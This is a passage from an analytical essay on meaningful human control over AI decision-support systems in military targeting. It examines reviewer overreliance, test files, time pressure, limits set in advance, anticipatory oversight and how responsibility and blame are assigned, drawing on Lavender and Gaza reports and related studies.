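In targeting, an overall rejection rate that looks healthy could conceal selective adherence. Suppose reviewers reject 20 percent of names overall, but 35 percent from one district and 5 percent from another that they regard as hostile. If the software makes mistakes equally often in both districts, innocent people in the second have far less protection. The reviewers do change the software's results, but partly based on where people live.

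### Training and interface design

The evidence is mixed on whether showing reviewers explanations helps them. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Teams of people and AI were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and the system's confidence in it.

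Baum and colleagues argue that a reviewer cannot decide responsibly without the software's reasons. This does not refute them, because they do not claim that the reasons will always improve the decision. An explanation can help an officer find a mistake if she can compare it with other information. Otherwise, it may only make the recommendation sound more convincing. For example, a man who has moved three times since October seems suspicious until she learns that most of his neighbours have done the same.

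Other designs use cognitive forcing, which makes the user think before accepting an answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists studies on using cognitive forcing to reduce overreliance and on "reflection machines" meant to increase meaningful human control over support systems. Kahn and colleagues also cite evidence that the most effective designs encourage people to question an algorithm's output and verify it independently.

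A targeting interface could apply these ideas by hiding the software's score until the officer had read the evidence and written down whether it justified an attack. She would then see the score and the reasons for it. If her judgment differed from the score, she would have to say what further evidence could settle the matter. This would take longer than clicking "approve", but Amoroso and colleagues think systems should deliberately slow people down when the stakes are high. They also want training to build "reflective skepticism" as well as familiarity with the procedure. Such training may be especially useful for AI enthusiasts, since Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes research in which people with a positive view of AI appeared to be at higher risk of being misled by it.

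An army could test whether human review works by adding files on people whose status it already knows, with safeguards to ensure that nobody attacks them. It would have to count both civilians approved and fighters rejected, because a reviewer who rejects everyone approves no civilians. Suppose it plants 50 files on fighters and 50 on civilians. Officer A approves 49 of the fighters and 45 of the civilians, while Officer B approves 45 fighters and 5 civilians. On a real list where 90 percent of the people were fighters, A would approve about 97 percent of the names and B about 82 percent. A would approve nine of every ten civilians on that list, compared with one in ten for B, yet A's high approval rate might be mistaken for a sign of excellent software.

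### Feeling in control

Asking reviewers whether they feel in control is a much weaker test. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried to measure control in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. Their 21 participants, none with medical training, played doctors sharing out scarce hospital beds during a pandemic. Each participant handled 16 patients in each of four arrangements: alone, with advice from an AI, dividing the patients with an AI, or leaving every decision to an AI they had given instructions.

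A medical expert judged that 54 percent of all decisions complied with the ethical guidelines. Compliance was highest when the person and the AI divided the patients, and significantly lower when the AI made every decision. Yet people's ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the arrangements. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest difference, but it provides no evidence that people can feel when they have lost control.

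Compliance with guidelines is also an imperfect measure of good judgment. Some participants sent a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to an ordinary ward, contrary to the guidelines, to save an intensive-care bed for someone in greater need. The guidelines had not anticipated this reason, and the ability to respond to such reasons is one of the main arguments for having a human reviewer.

Van den Bosch and colleagues also tried to measure moral control, by which they mean a person's ability to make the team act on that person's values. They asked participants whether factors such as age or profession should affect who got a bed, then checked whether their decisions reflected those views. They found no relationship, and suspect that the way they elicited the values was at fault. An army therefore has no established instrument for showing that its reviewers bring moral judgment to targeting.

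### How much time review would take

Lavender's list reportedly held 37,000 names at its largest. Reviewing every name would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 37,000 hours at an hour each. The table applies these totals to reviewers who work ten hours a day.

| Time per name | Total hours | Days needed by 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1 | 1 |
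| 10 minutes | 6,167 | 31 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 185 | 124 |

An hour per file is only an illustration, since some files would take minutes and others days. But the last row shows that a large army could carefully review even a very long list. Kahn and colleagues report that American units using the Maven system needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. If software frees almost 2,000 people, 124 reviewers would be about 6 percent of them. Finding enough people with the right languages and local knowledge would be harder than freeing up the staff time.

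An army also needs to review only the people it is about to attack. In the first 35 days of the Gaza war, the average was about 430 targets a day. At that rate, 43 reviewers working ten-hour days could spend an hour on each target. They would have to do the work shortly before each strike, since files go out of date.

Sources disagree about how long Israeli officers spent reviewing each name. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think early reports that officers had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Longer reviews would have helped only if officers could use the time to question a name rather than confirm that it met the commanders' standard.

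Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure that is inherent in a situation from pressure that people impose. Their example of inherent pressure is a warning of nuclear attack, because a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. AI might detect the launch sooner and so give leaders longer to decide. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so they would have to check the AI's warning. If the AI detected the launch four minutes sooner and the check took six minutes, leaders would have two minutes less to decide.

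The pressure reported from Gaza came mostly from superiors who wanted more targets. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice broke the legal duty to take precautions, but their conclusion depends on officers' accounts that the Israeli military disputes.

A commander could reply that delay also endangers lives, because a fighter the army spares today may kill someone tomorrow. That is a good reason to hurry in an emergency, but a poor one when an army has tracked a junior suspect for days and waits until he has gone home to attack.

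### Whether an officer can say no

Having time to review a recommendation does little to help officers who expect trouble if they reject it. Amoroso and colleagues describe how the incentives can favour approval. Subordinates tend to copy their superiors' attitude. Officers who wrongly override the software will take the blame personally, but they can blame the software if they follow a bad recommendation.

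One way to test whether officers are free to refuse is to look at what happens after they do. If a superior sends the same file to a colleague, who approves it an hour later, the first officer's judgment made no difference to the man in the file. A second opinion is reasonable if it comes with new evidence or an answer to the first officer's objection, but without either, the army is just looking for someone who will approve the file.

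Officers also need to be free to refuse a strike for moral reasons, not only when the software has made a mistake. Even if a fighter is a lawful target and the expected harm to civilians is within the limit, an officer may judge it wrong to kill him at dinner with his family when he could be attacked on the road tomorrow. She cannot act on that judgment if the review form accepts only "wrong person" and "too many civilians" as grounds for refusal.

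### What a reviewer never sees

Even an excellent reviewer examines only the names she receives. Amoroso and colleagues link this to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", the habit of building the best story from the information at hand and neglecting what is missing. A file full of suspicious calls leads the officer to ask whether the calls are suspicious enough, but not what the man does all day or whether a different operation would make this strike unnecessary.

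The reviewer also cannot see patterns across files. Suppose that 400 of the 500 men listed in one month come from districts under evacuation orders, which hold half the population. The software may be detecting displacement instead of membership of an armed group, but each file could look convincing on its own. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs together and redesign or retrain the system if necessary. In targeting, systemic oversight would also include finding out who died in past strikes.

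An army can reduce the effect of selection by mixing in files on men whom the software did not choose, again with safeguards against attacking them. If reviewers who cannot see the scores approve these men as targets nearly as often as those on the list, they must find almost any file persuasive. The army could also have analysts propose targets before they see the software's list, to find out how much the list narrows their choices.

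The reviewer's view would still be incomplete, but complete knowledge is too much to ask. Commanders have always depended on what scouts and analysts chose to report, but a good commander could question the scout and send someone to look again. The reviewer of a software-generated list needs equivalent powers, such as ordering an hour of drone video or asking a linguist to listen to a call.

### Whether people would do better alone

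Defenders of support systems can point out that people also make terrible mistakes when they don't rely on them. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. If they had trusted the system more, they might not have fired.

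TNO's triage experiment may support the same conclusion, since people complied with the guidelines least when they worked alone. But everyone worked alone first, so lack of practice may explain some of the difference. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight can introduce errors and bias, so a human reviewer may make a good system worse.

These are good reasons not to treat unaided human judgment as the standard, and a careless human process can fail the tracking condition too. But one process can be better than another without either meeting the condition. If hurried officers kill fewer civilians with the software than without it, an army has a strong reason to use it, but the army still has to explain why the officers have so little time.

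The Vincennes case also does not support removing the reviewer. The crew needed to weigh the system's identification against their own fears, and an officer must do the same when the software instead mislabels a civilian as a fighter. Both must be able to tell when to trust the machine, and the cadets' results suggest that some people can do this better than others.

### What review can restore

Review can restore tracking of an outcome reason, such as the fact that the man is a civilian, if the reviewer's evidence depends on that fact in a way the score does not. Two minutes with a translator who has heard his calls may therefore help the reviewer more than two extra hours with the same phone records.

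Human review can improve outcomes even if it covers only some cases. If analysts carefully examine one name in ten, discover that the software confuses displaced people with fighters and correct the fault, they protect many people whose files they never opened. But to avoid treating people as mere numbers, someone has to consider each man on a list before the army attacks him. A 10 percent sample of 1,000 men leaves 900 whom nobody has considered, even if it shows that the list is extremely accurate.

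The moral judgment need not take long once the evidence is available. An officer who knows that a man launched rockets this morning and is preparing to launch more can see within seconds what she could honestly tell him. Most of the hour goes on finding out whether he did launch them and is preparing more. She must also consider the people near him, who may not appear in the file, and whether he can be stopped without endangering them.

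The reviewer who makes the moral judgment must also be able to affect the decision. If an analyst writes a careful objection but the commander sees only a green light beside the target's name, the objection cannot influence the decision to strike. The commander does not have to repeat the analyst's work, but does have to read the grounds for attacking this particular person, along with any objections, and decide whether the grounds are good enough.

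Outsiders can never be certain that an officer has considered someone. But if officers regularly give specific grounds in their own words, catch civilians planted as tests, and sometimes refuse lawful targets, there is good reason to think their judgment makes a difference. The process would then respond to reasons the software does not represent, and step 5 of the argument would be false for that process.

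These conditions are demanding but achievable when the army controls the pace. They become impossible to meet when a missile is seconds away or communications have failed, because the reviewer cannot gather evidence or may be unable to intervene at all. Any regard for the people the response might kill then has to come from earlier decisions by someone who had time to think.

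## Whether limits set in advance can carry moral reasons into targeting

The other main reply to the argument from moral reasons is that a targeting process might respond to good moral reasons if they shape limits set in advance, even when nobody has time to think about them during the strike. Long before a strike, designers and commanders can restrict the categories of target the software may search for, set the score above which a person becomes a candidate, cap the expected number of civilian deaths, and list conditions that return a case to a human.

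In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) call moral decisions made in advance "prior control", as opposed to "realtime control", which people exercise when the moral problem arises. A commander who decides a week before a strike has time to consult lawyers and argue about hard cases, but doesn't know who will be in the targeted house. An officer may know this at the last minute, with little time left to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and leaving room for late adjustments.

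A person decides more in advance when they describe the target more precisely. A guided torpedo only carries out a decision the crew made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound leaves a little more undecided, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat leaves much more.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compares prior control with advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" recording what they authorise an autonomous weapon to do. They would first work with the weapon in exercises and simulations, where developers can slow down a very fast system so that people can think through each step. The comparison is limited because commanders, unlike patients, decide about strangers who have no say.

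### Extending a will or offloading it

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon through limits set in advance, even if they cannot intervene after launch. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, launch it at night when farmers are indoors, and require several sensors to agree before it attacks.

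Wood calls a system "will-extending" when it carries out its users' decisions and they understand it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Such a weapon might still hit a bulldozer by mistake, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building might kill someone he doesn't know about, but nobody would say the soldier has no control over the grenade.

A "will-offloading" system instead leads people to defer to it. Wood regards support systems as the typical example, though he accepts that good design and training can prevent this deference. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think about targets, bystanders and limits before launching it, whereas the user of a support system often becomes involved only once a recommendation is on the screen, and then tends to trust it too much. If Wood is right, people may have better control over a weapon that nobody can recall than over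 a target list that an officer approves name by name.

Wood is right that a human at the last step does not guarantee control, but the contrast he draws between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems depends more on how people use them than on the systems themselves. A commander could launch an autonomous weapon on its factory settings with hardly any thought, or could decide which men to look for, on what grounds and where not to attack them before asking a support system to search. Wood assumes that those who use autonomous weapons are competent and act in good faith. If we assume the same about those who use support systems, much of the contrast disappears.

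A system can also extend someone's will without responding to good reasons. For example, officers in Gaza reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold because their superiors wanted more targets, and the longer list that resulted extended the superiors' will.

Wood would accept this, because he rejects the tracking condition. His counterexample is an office thermostat. Its owner controls it, although it cannot respond to a visiting colleague's medical need for a warm room. Wood thinks an owner who forgets to turn up the heating has neglected a moral obligation but has not lost control of the thermostat.

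The tracking condition applies to the owner and the thermostat together, and the owner could have remembered his colleague's illness and changed the setting. The objection therefore works only against those who require the device itself to track moral reasons. Wood also considers a version in which the owner can change the setting only early in the morning. He can then respond to a visit he knows about at breakfast, but not to one he learns about when the colleague phones at noon, however much he cares. Limits set in advance likewise can reflect only the reasons that people foresaw, unless someone can change them or step in later.

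### Checks before the final approval

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians. He looks for checks an army can make at points other than the officer's approval of the target, which is where discussions of preventing mistaken attacks tend to focus. He uses press reports about Lavender and Where's Daddy? as an illustration, without assuming they are accurate. The table applies his stages to a list of suspected fighters.

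| Stage | Possible mistake | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification: deciding which groups are lawful targets | Lawyers include a group of civilians, such as police officers with no military role | Establish why each category of person has lost protection |
| Choice of method and features | Developers choose features that many civilians share | Measure how often the features pick out civilians, and compare the result with human analysis |
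| Classification: deciding who belongs to the group | The software malfunctions, or the reviewer misses an error | Test the software, and give the reviewer evidence that it did not use |
| Identification and location | The army attacks someone else, or the wrong building | Confirm the person's identity and location by separate means, such as a camera as well as a phone |

The last stage needs its own checks because a correct list does not prevent an attack on the wrong building. Wolf mentions the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, when the attackers mistook the embassy for another building. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform identifies and locates him at the same time. With a list, an army first decides that a man is a fighter and later tries to find him, so it can go wrong twice. If it were right 90 percent of the time at each step, and the errors were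 unrelated, it would be right about both only 81 percent of the time.

Some checks are easier if the software can detect the fact that makes someone a lawful target. Wolf's example is a person carrying munitions for an armed group. A uniform is only a proxy for membership of enemy forces, though a very reliable one in many wars between states. When fighters don't wear uniforms, developers may combine many weak proxies into a score, and then someone has to decide what score is high enough.

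Wolf illustrates the dilemma with a group in which a person who shows every chosen feature has a 99 percent probability of being a fighter, but only half of the fighters show them all. Suppose there are 1,000 fighters, and a looser rule that requires only nine-tenths of the features finds 800 of them. Suppose also that 90 percent of the people this rule lists are fighters.

| Rule | Fighters listed | Fighters missed | Civilians listed |
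|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature | 500 | 500 | 5 |
| Nine-tenths of the features | 800 | 200 | 89 |

The looser rule adds 384 people to the list, of whom 84 are civilians. More than one in five of the people added are therefore listed by mistake, although the list as a whole is still 90 percent correct. A commander who sees only the overall figure will not notice how much weaker the case is against the people just above the threshold.

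Wolf thinks armies may weigh such checks against the time and staff they require and the targets missed because of them. On his reading of the law, a precaution is feasible, and so required, if its benefit to civilians outweighs these military drawbacks. For instance, halving the errors in a list of 1,000 names would take 100 civilians off the list if 20% of the names were wrong, but only five if 1% were wrong. An army that has never measured its error rate cannot make this comparison, so Wolf puts measuring it first.

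The measurement has to be made where the army will use the software. Wolf describes a program trained where most of the fighters belonged to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. If an army used it where civilians also belonged to the fighters' ethnic group, the program might wrongly flag many more of them, so a threshold that was cautious where the program was trained could be reckless in the new location.

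These checks mainly protect people from mistakes about who or where someone is. Wolf notes that attacking a man at home raises a separate legal question about the duty to minimise harm to those around him. He also accepts that better verification does not answer some ethical objections.

### Revising the limits after use

Because nobody foresees every relevant reason, people also need a way to correct the limits. Baum and colleagues propose one in their account of anticipatory oversight, which concerns AI agents that take many actions without asking permission. Their example is a software secretary that works for the head of a research group. They analyze responsibility only for a single person in charge, leaving out institutions and shared command. Applying their account to an army is therefore an extrapolation.

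The person in charge writes down a "normative agenda", which sets the terms on which the system may act and expresses that person's more distant reasons, such as plans and values. It contains four kinds of material. For a support system that proposes targets, they might look like this:

- Purposes: help to stop rocket fire from a particular district.
- Authorisation boundaries: never propose an attack on a home, and never rely on a location more than ten minutes old.
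- Considerations: a man may have changed his address because of an evacuation order.
- Escalation triggers: refer the case to a commander if a child may be present, if the evidence conflicts, or if nobody knows who is in the building.

The trigger for unknown occupants is important because a trigger for children works only if the data show that a child may be there. Triggers can also save reviewers' time. At the reported Gaza rate of 430 targets a day, a trigger that referred one case in ten would produce 43 referrals a day, and five people working ten-hour days could spend an hour on each. But if the army seldom knew who was in a building, the trigger for unknown occupants would refer almost every case. The army would then have to gather better information or attack fewer targets.

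Anticipatory oversight is a cycle in which people write the agenda, the system operates under it, and people then inspect the results and revise the agenda. Inspection can reveal commitments nobody had thought to write down. For example, the head of the research group may realise she wants a stricter rule on confidential manuscripts only after finding that her software secretary has forwarded several, each time for a sensible reason.

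She can apologise and change the rule, but correcting a system after a mistaken strike does not help the people it killed. An army should therefore complete as many rounds of correction as possible before using the system in combat. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft agendas in simulations, much as Devitt does. They add that people should postpone using a high-risk system until they can inspect and correct its conduct in this way. Simulations will still miss some effects of war, such as the mass displacement in Gaza that made changes of address an unreliable sign of membership in an armed group.

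Baum and colleagues also argue that the person in charge is answerable for harm that falls within their role, even if they did nothing wrong. Being answerable means that others can demand an explanation from them, though they may not deserve blame. A commander might reply that the limits were sensible and that nobody could have foreseen the case. The developer may also have to answer if the software failed to follow the limits. Holding one of them answerable does not make the other less so, because answerability is not a fixed amount divided between them.

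This arrangement can produce the "illusion of control" that Baum and colleagues warn of, in which an organisation produces agendas and inspection records but does not change what its system does. One sign would be that an army had inspected thousands of strikes without ever tightening a limit as a result.

### When the reasons do not settle the matter

Even a well-informed commander with plenty of time may find that the reasons do not single out one option as best. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) argues that this is common and that theorists of meaningful human control have overlooked it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better for that person, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal in value.

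Kozlovski does not discuss proportionality, but proportionality decisions can have the same structure. Suppose the commander of a rocket unit is in a house with five civilians. A strike tonight would kill him but put all five at risk. If the army waits until morning, it may be able to attack him alone on the road, but he may escape and order further attacks. Officers and lawyers agree on the facts and their probabilities, and after careful thought they find neither option better.

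One civilian then leaves the house, so four are now at risk. The case for striking is stronger because nothing else has changed. If striking and waiting had been exactly equal before, striking would now be better. Yet the officers and lawyers may reasonably think that there is still no best option. If so, the two options were not equal when five civilians were at risk. The life of the person who left still matters, but the comparison between civilian lives and the advantage of killing the commander is too rough for a difference of one life to settle the choice.

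Some cases are still clear. Striking would be better if the commander were alone, and waiting would be better if 50 civilians were with him. For some numbers of civilians in between, careful people cannot derive the answer from the reasons.

Kozlovski reports that some philosophers explain such cases by ignorance, meaning that one option is better but the person choosing can't tell which. Others blame vague concepts or the difficulty of comparing very different kinds of value. The officers face much the same problem on all these views, because no further fact about the house would tell them what to do.

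The law may not settle the matter either, because in this range the proportionality rule may permit the strike without requiring it, so the officers would still have to decide whether to carry it out.

A fixed limit can hide that choice. A limit of five expected civilian deaths allows the strike both before and after the civilian leaves, while a limit of four allows it only afterwards. Either way, an officer who treats permission as enough reason to attack never makes the choice, and the person who set the limit may not have thought about it either.

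The limit also creates a sharp boundary that the moral reasons lack. In the earlier example of a house with nine residents and a limit of five, officers may strike if 55 percent of the neighbourhood's residents remain, because the estimate is 4.95. A few more active phones in the neighbourhood could raise the share to 56 percent and the estimate to 5.04, and officers could then no longer strike.

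### What this does to tracking and tracing

Kozlovski reads the tracking condition as requiring a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result. A system cannot do this if the weighing has no single result. He examines three proposals about which reasons a system should track and finds that none solves this problem.

Veluwenkamp proposes tracking only reasons that really hold, but those reasons often fail to settle a choice. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would place moral boundaries on where and how a system operates. These boundaries remove some options but can leave hard choices. For example, a ban on attacking homes does not settle whether to attack a man on a road where other people are walking.

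Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would rank reasons on their scale from near to distant, so that a system could determine which ones take priority. Kozlovski objects that this may require a unit of measurement that doesn't exist. He imagines an officer responding to soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. The officer could negotiate, punish them or do some of both, and has to consider both justice and discipline. Software could assign numbers to justice and discipline and calculate an "ideal" response, but Kozlovski thinks this is evidently absurd.

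These arguments count against calculating a single right answer in every case, but they do not show that tracking is impossible. A process can reliably refuse strikes when the reasons clearly count against them, and change its behaviour when the facts make an unclear case clear. In unclear cases, either choice is compatible with the reasons, so a process could track the reasons well and still leave part of the decision to someone's judgment.

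Tracing is harder to preserve, because it requires someone who understands the process and accepts responsibility for it. Kozlovski distinguishes three kinds of responsibility: being open to blame for an action, being able to justify it, and having made a choice that expresses one's own values. A reviewer who can see that a recommendation did not rest on a bad reason may know enough to be open to blame, but the other two kinds of responsibility require more.

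Kozlovski illustrates the difficulty with a meal planner that recommends a banana instead of a pear because bananas are creamy. That is a reason to choose the banana, but it doesn't explain why creaminess should count for more than the pear's sweetness. Similarly, a doctor who gives an organ to one patient cannot justify the decision to another patient just by listing facts in the first one's favour. The officer in the rocket commander's case could say that the commander was dangerous and that the estimate was within the limit, but neither fact explains why the army did not wait until morning.

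Kozlovski adds that people who see good reasons on both sides may be reluctant to contest the software's recommendation. The officer may then approve a strike based on a value judgment that nobody consciously made, or that a developer made years earlier.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is to have the software flag such cases and leave the choice to a person. To detect them, it could compare the options under several reasonable ways of weighing civilian harm against military advantage. If striking came out better under some and waiting came out better under others, it would make no recommendation. Kozlovski warns that this could make a system much less useful if such cases are common. That loss of usefulness may be worth accepting in targeting, where the alternative is to kill people based on an arbitrary weighting.

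An army could also replace its single limit with a range. It might, for illustration, rule out strikes expected to kill more than ten civilians and require a commander to give written reasons for any strike expected to kill between one and ten. Both ends of the range would still be somewhat arbitrary, but at the lower end a small change in the estimate would affect only whether a commander had to give reasons, not whether the strike was allowed.

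Another remedy is "precisification", choosing one precise version of a vague standard. An army might stipulate that harm counts as "excessive" above a certain number of deaths for a certain rank of target. This makes decisions consistent and easy to check, and it may be the only practical method when there are only seconds to decide. But a different number might have been just as reasonable, so the people who set the limit should be able to explain their choice and should not present it as a discovery.

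The philosopher Ruth Chang instead thinks that when reasons do not settle a choice, people can commit themselves to one option and thereby give themselves a new reason to choose it. A government could commit itself to waiting whenever the reasons do not settle whether to strike, because it wants its country to be the kind that does not kill civilians in doubtful cases. Even a numerical limit could express such a commitment if a commander adopted it with these cases in mind and defended it publicly, but not if it rose whenever the army ran out of targets.

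Chang's view also raises a concern in war, because someone who commits to a career mainly binds themselves, whereas a commander who commits to a strike harms the people in the house. A commitment can explain why the army chose one permissible option over another, but it cannot make the strike permissible.

Kozlovski also mentions designing for human control without making reasons central. He thinks this could work for some systems but doubts that it could satisfy the tracking condition or suit most decision-support systems.

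### General limits and particular people

A general limit can protect people whom nobody has considered individually. If an army bans attacks on homes and obeys the ban, children at home are safer even if no officer knows they exist. A general limit can also be fairer than case-by-case judgment, because it gives people in a district that reviewers dislike the same protection as people elsewhere.

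The manner reason against treating persons as mere numbers is harder to satisfy with a limit set in advance, because it requires someone to consider the particular person under attack. A commander who sets a threshold of 80 does not know which man will later score 83. The commander can decide that members of a rocket unit are lawful targets, but cannot yet judge whether that man is one or whether there is a good reason to kill him.

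The difficulty is smaller when the category of target is defined by the conduct that justifies the attack. Suppose a commander authorises a defensive system to fire at any launcher preparing to fire rockets at a town. The commander can say in advance what would justify the attack to anyone operating the launcher, which is that they were about to kill people in the town. This justification would apply to each of them because they were acting together, as an artillery crew does. If the sensors reliably detect a launch in preparation, the commander has considered what matters most about the people under attack, without knowing their names. Civilians near the launcher would still need separate protection.

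A commander's reason for attacking fighters applies to a man only if he is a fighter, and a high membership score doesn't settle whether he is. Someone who sets a score threshold months in advance also can't decide, for each person who later exceeds it, whether to attack him at home on a given night or capture him instead.

Limits can still require someone else to make these judgments. For example, an army could make every attack on a named person an escalation trigger, which would work like the software lock that blocks a strike until an officer has justified it.

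### Whom people blame when control fails

Limits set in advance give designers and commanders more influence over each strike, so people might blame them more when something goes wrong. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) tested how members of the public assign responsibility in a medical case. Across two online experiments, a total of 780 participants considered an AI triage system that misclassified a patient, who died as a result. They rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

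In the first experiment, with 260 participants, ratings for the three human parties differed little between a system that needed the nurse's authorisation and one that only allowed her to intervene. Ratings for all three were significantly different when no human could intervene, and the difference was largest for the nurse.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse and the AI system did not change significantly. The effects on the IT staff and the board were statistically significant but fairly small, accounting for about 2 and 3 percent, respectively, of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained. Because the experiment varied tracking and tracing together, it cannot show which of them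 mattered.

The researchers describe this as blame shifting up the chain, but "spreading" is more accurate because the nurse's rating did not fall. This fits Baum and colleagues' view that one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. By contrast, *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found in one of three studies that blaming either a human or a machine more led people to blame the other less. The results may differ because the hospital case involved four parties instead of two.

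Public opinion does not determine who deserves blame, and people may judge soldiers differently from nurses. But if they judged a mistaken strike as these participants judged the patient's death, they would blame the commander more for setting a bad limit and still blame the officer who applied it.
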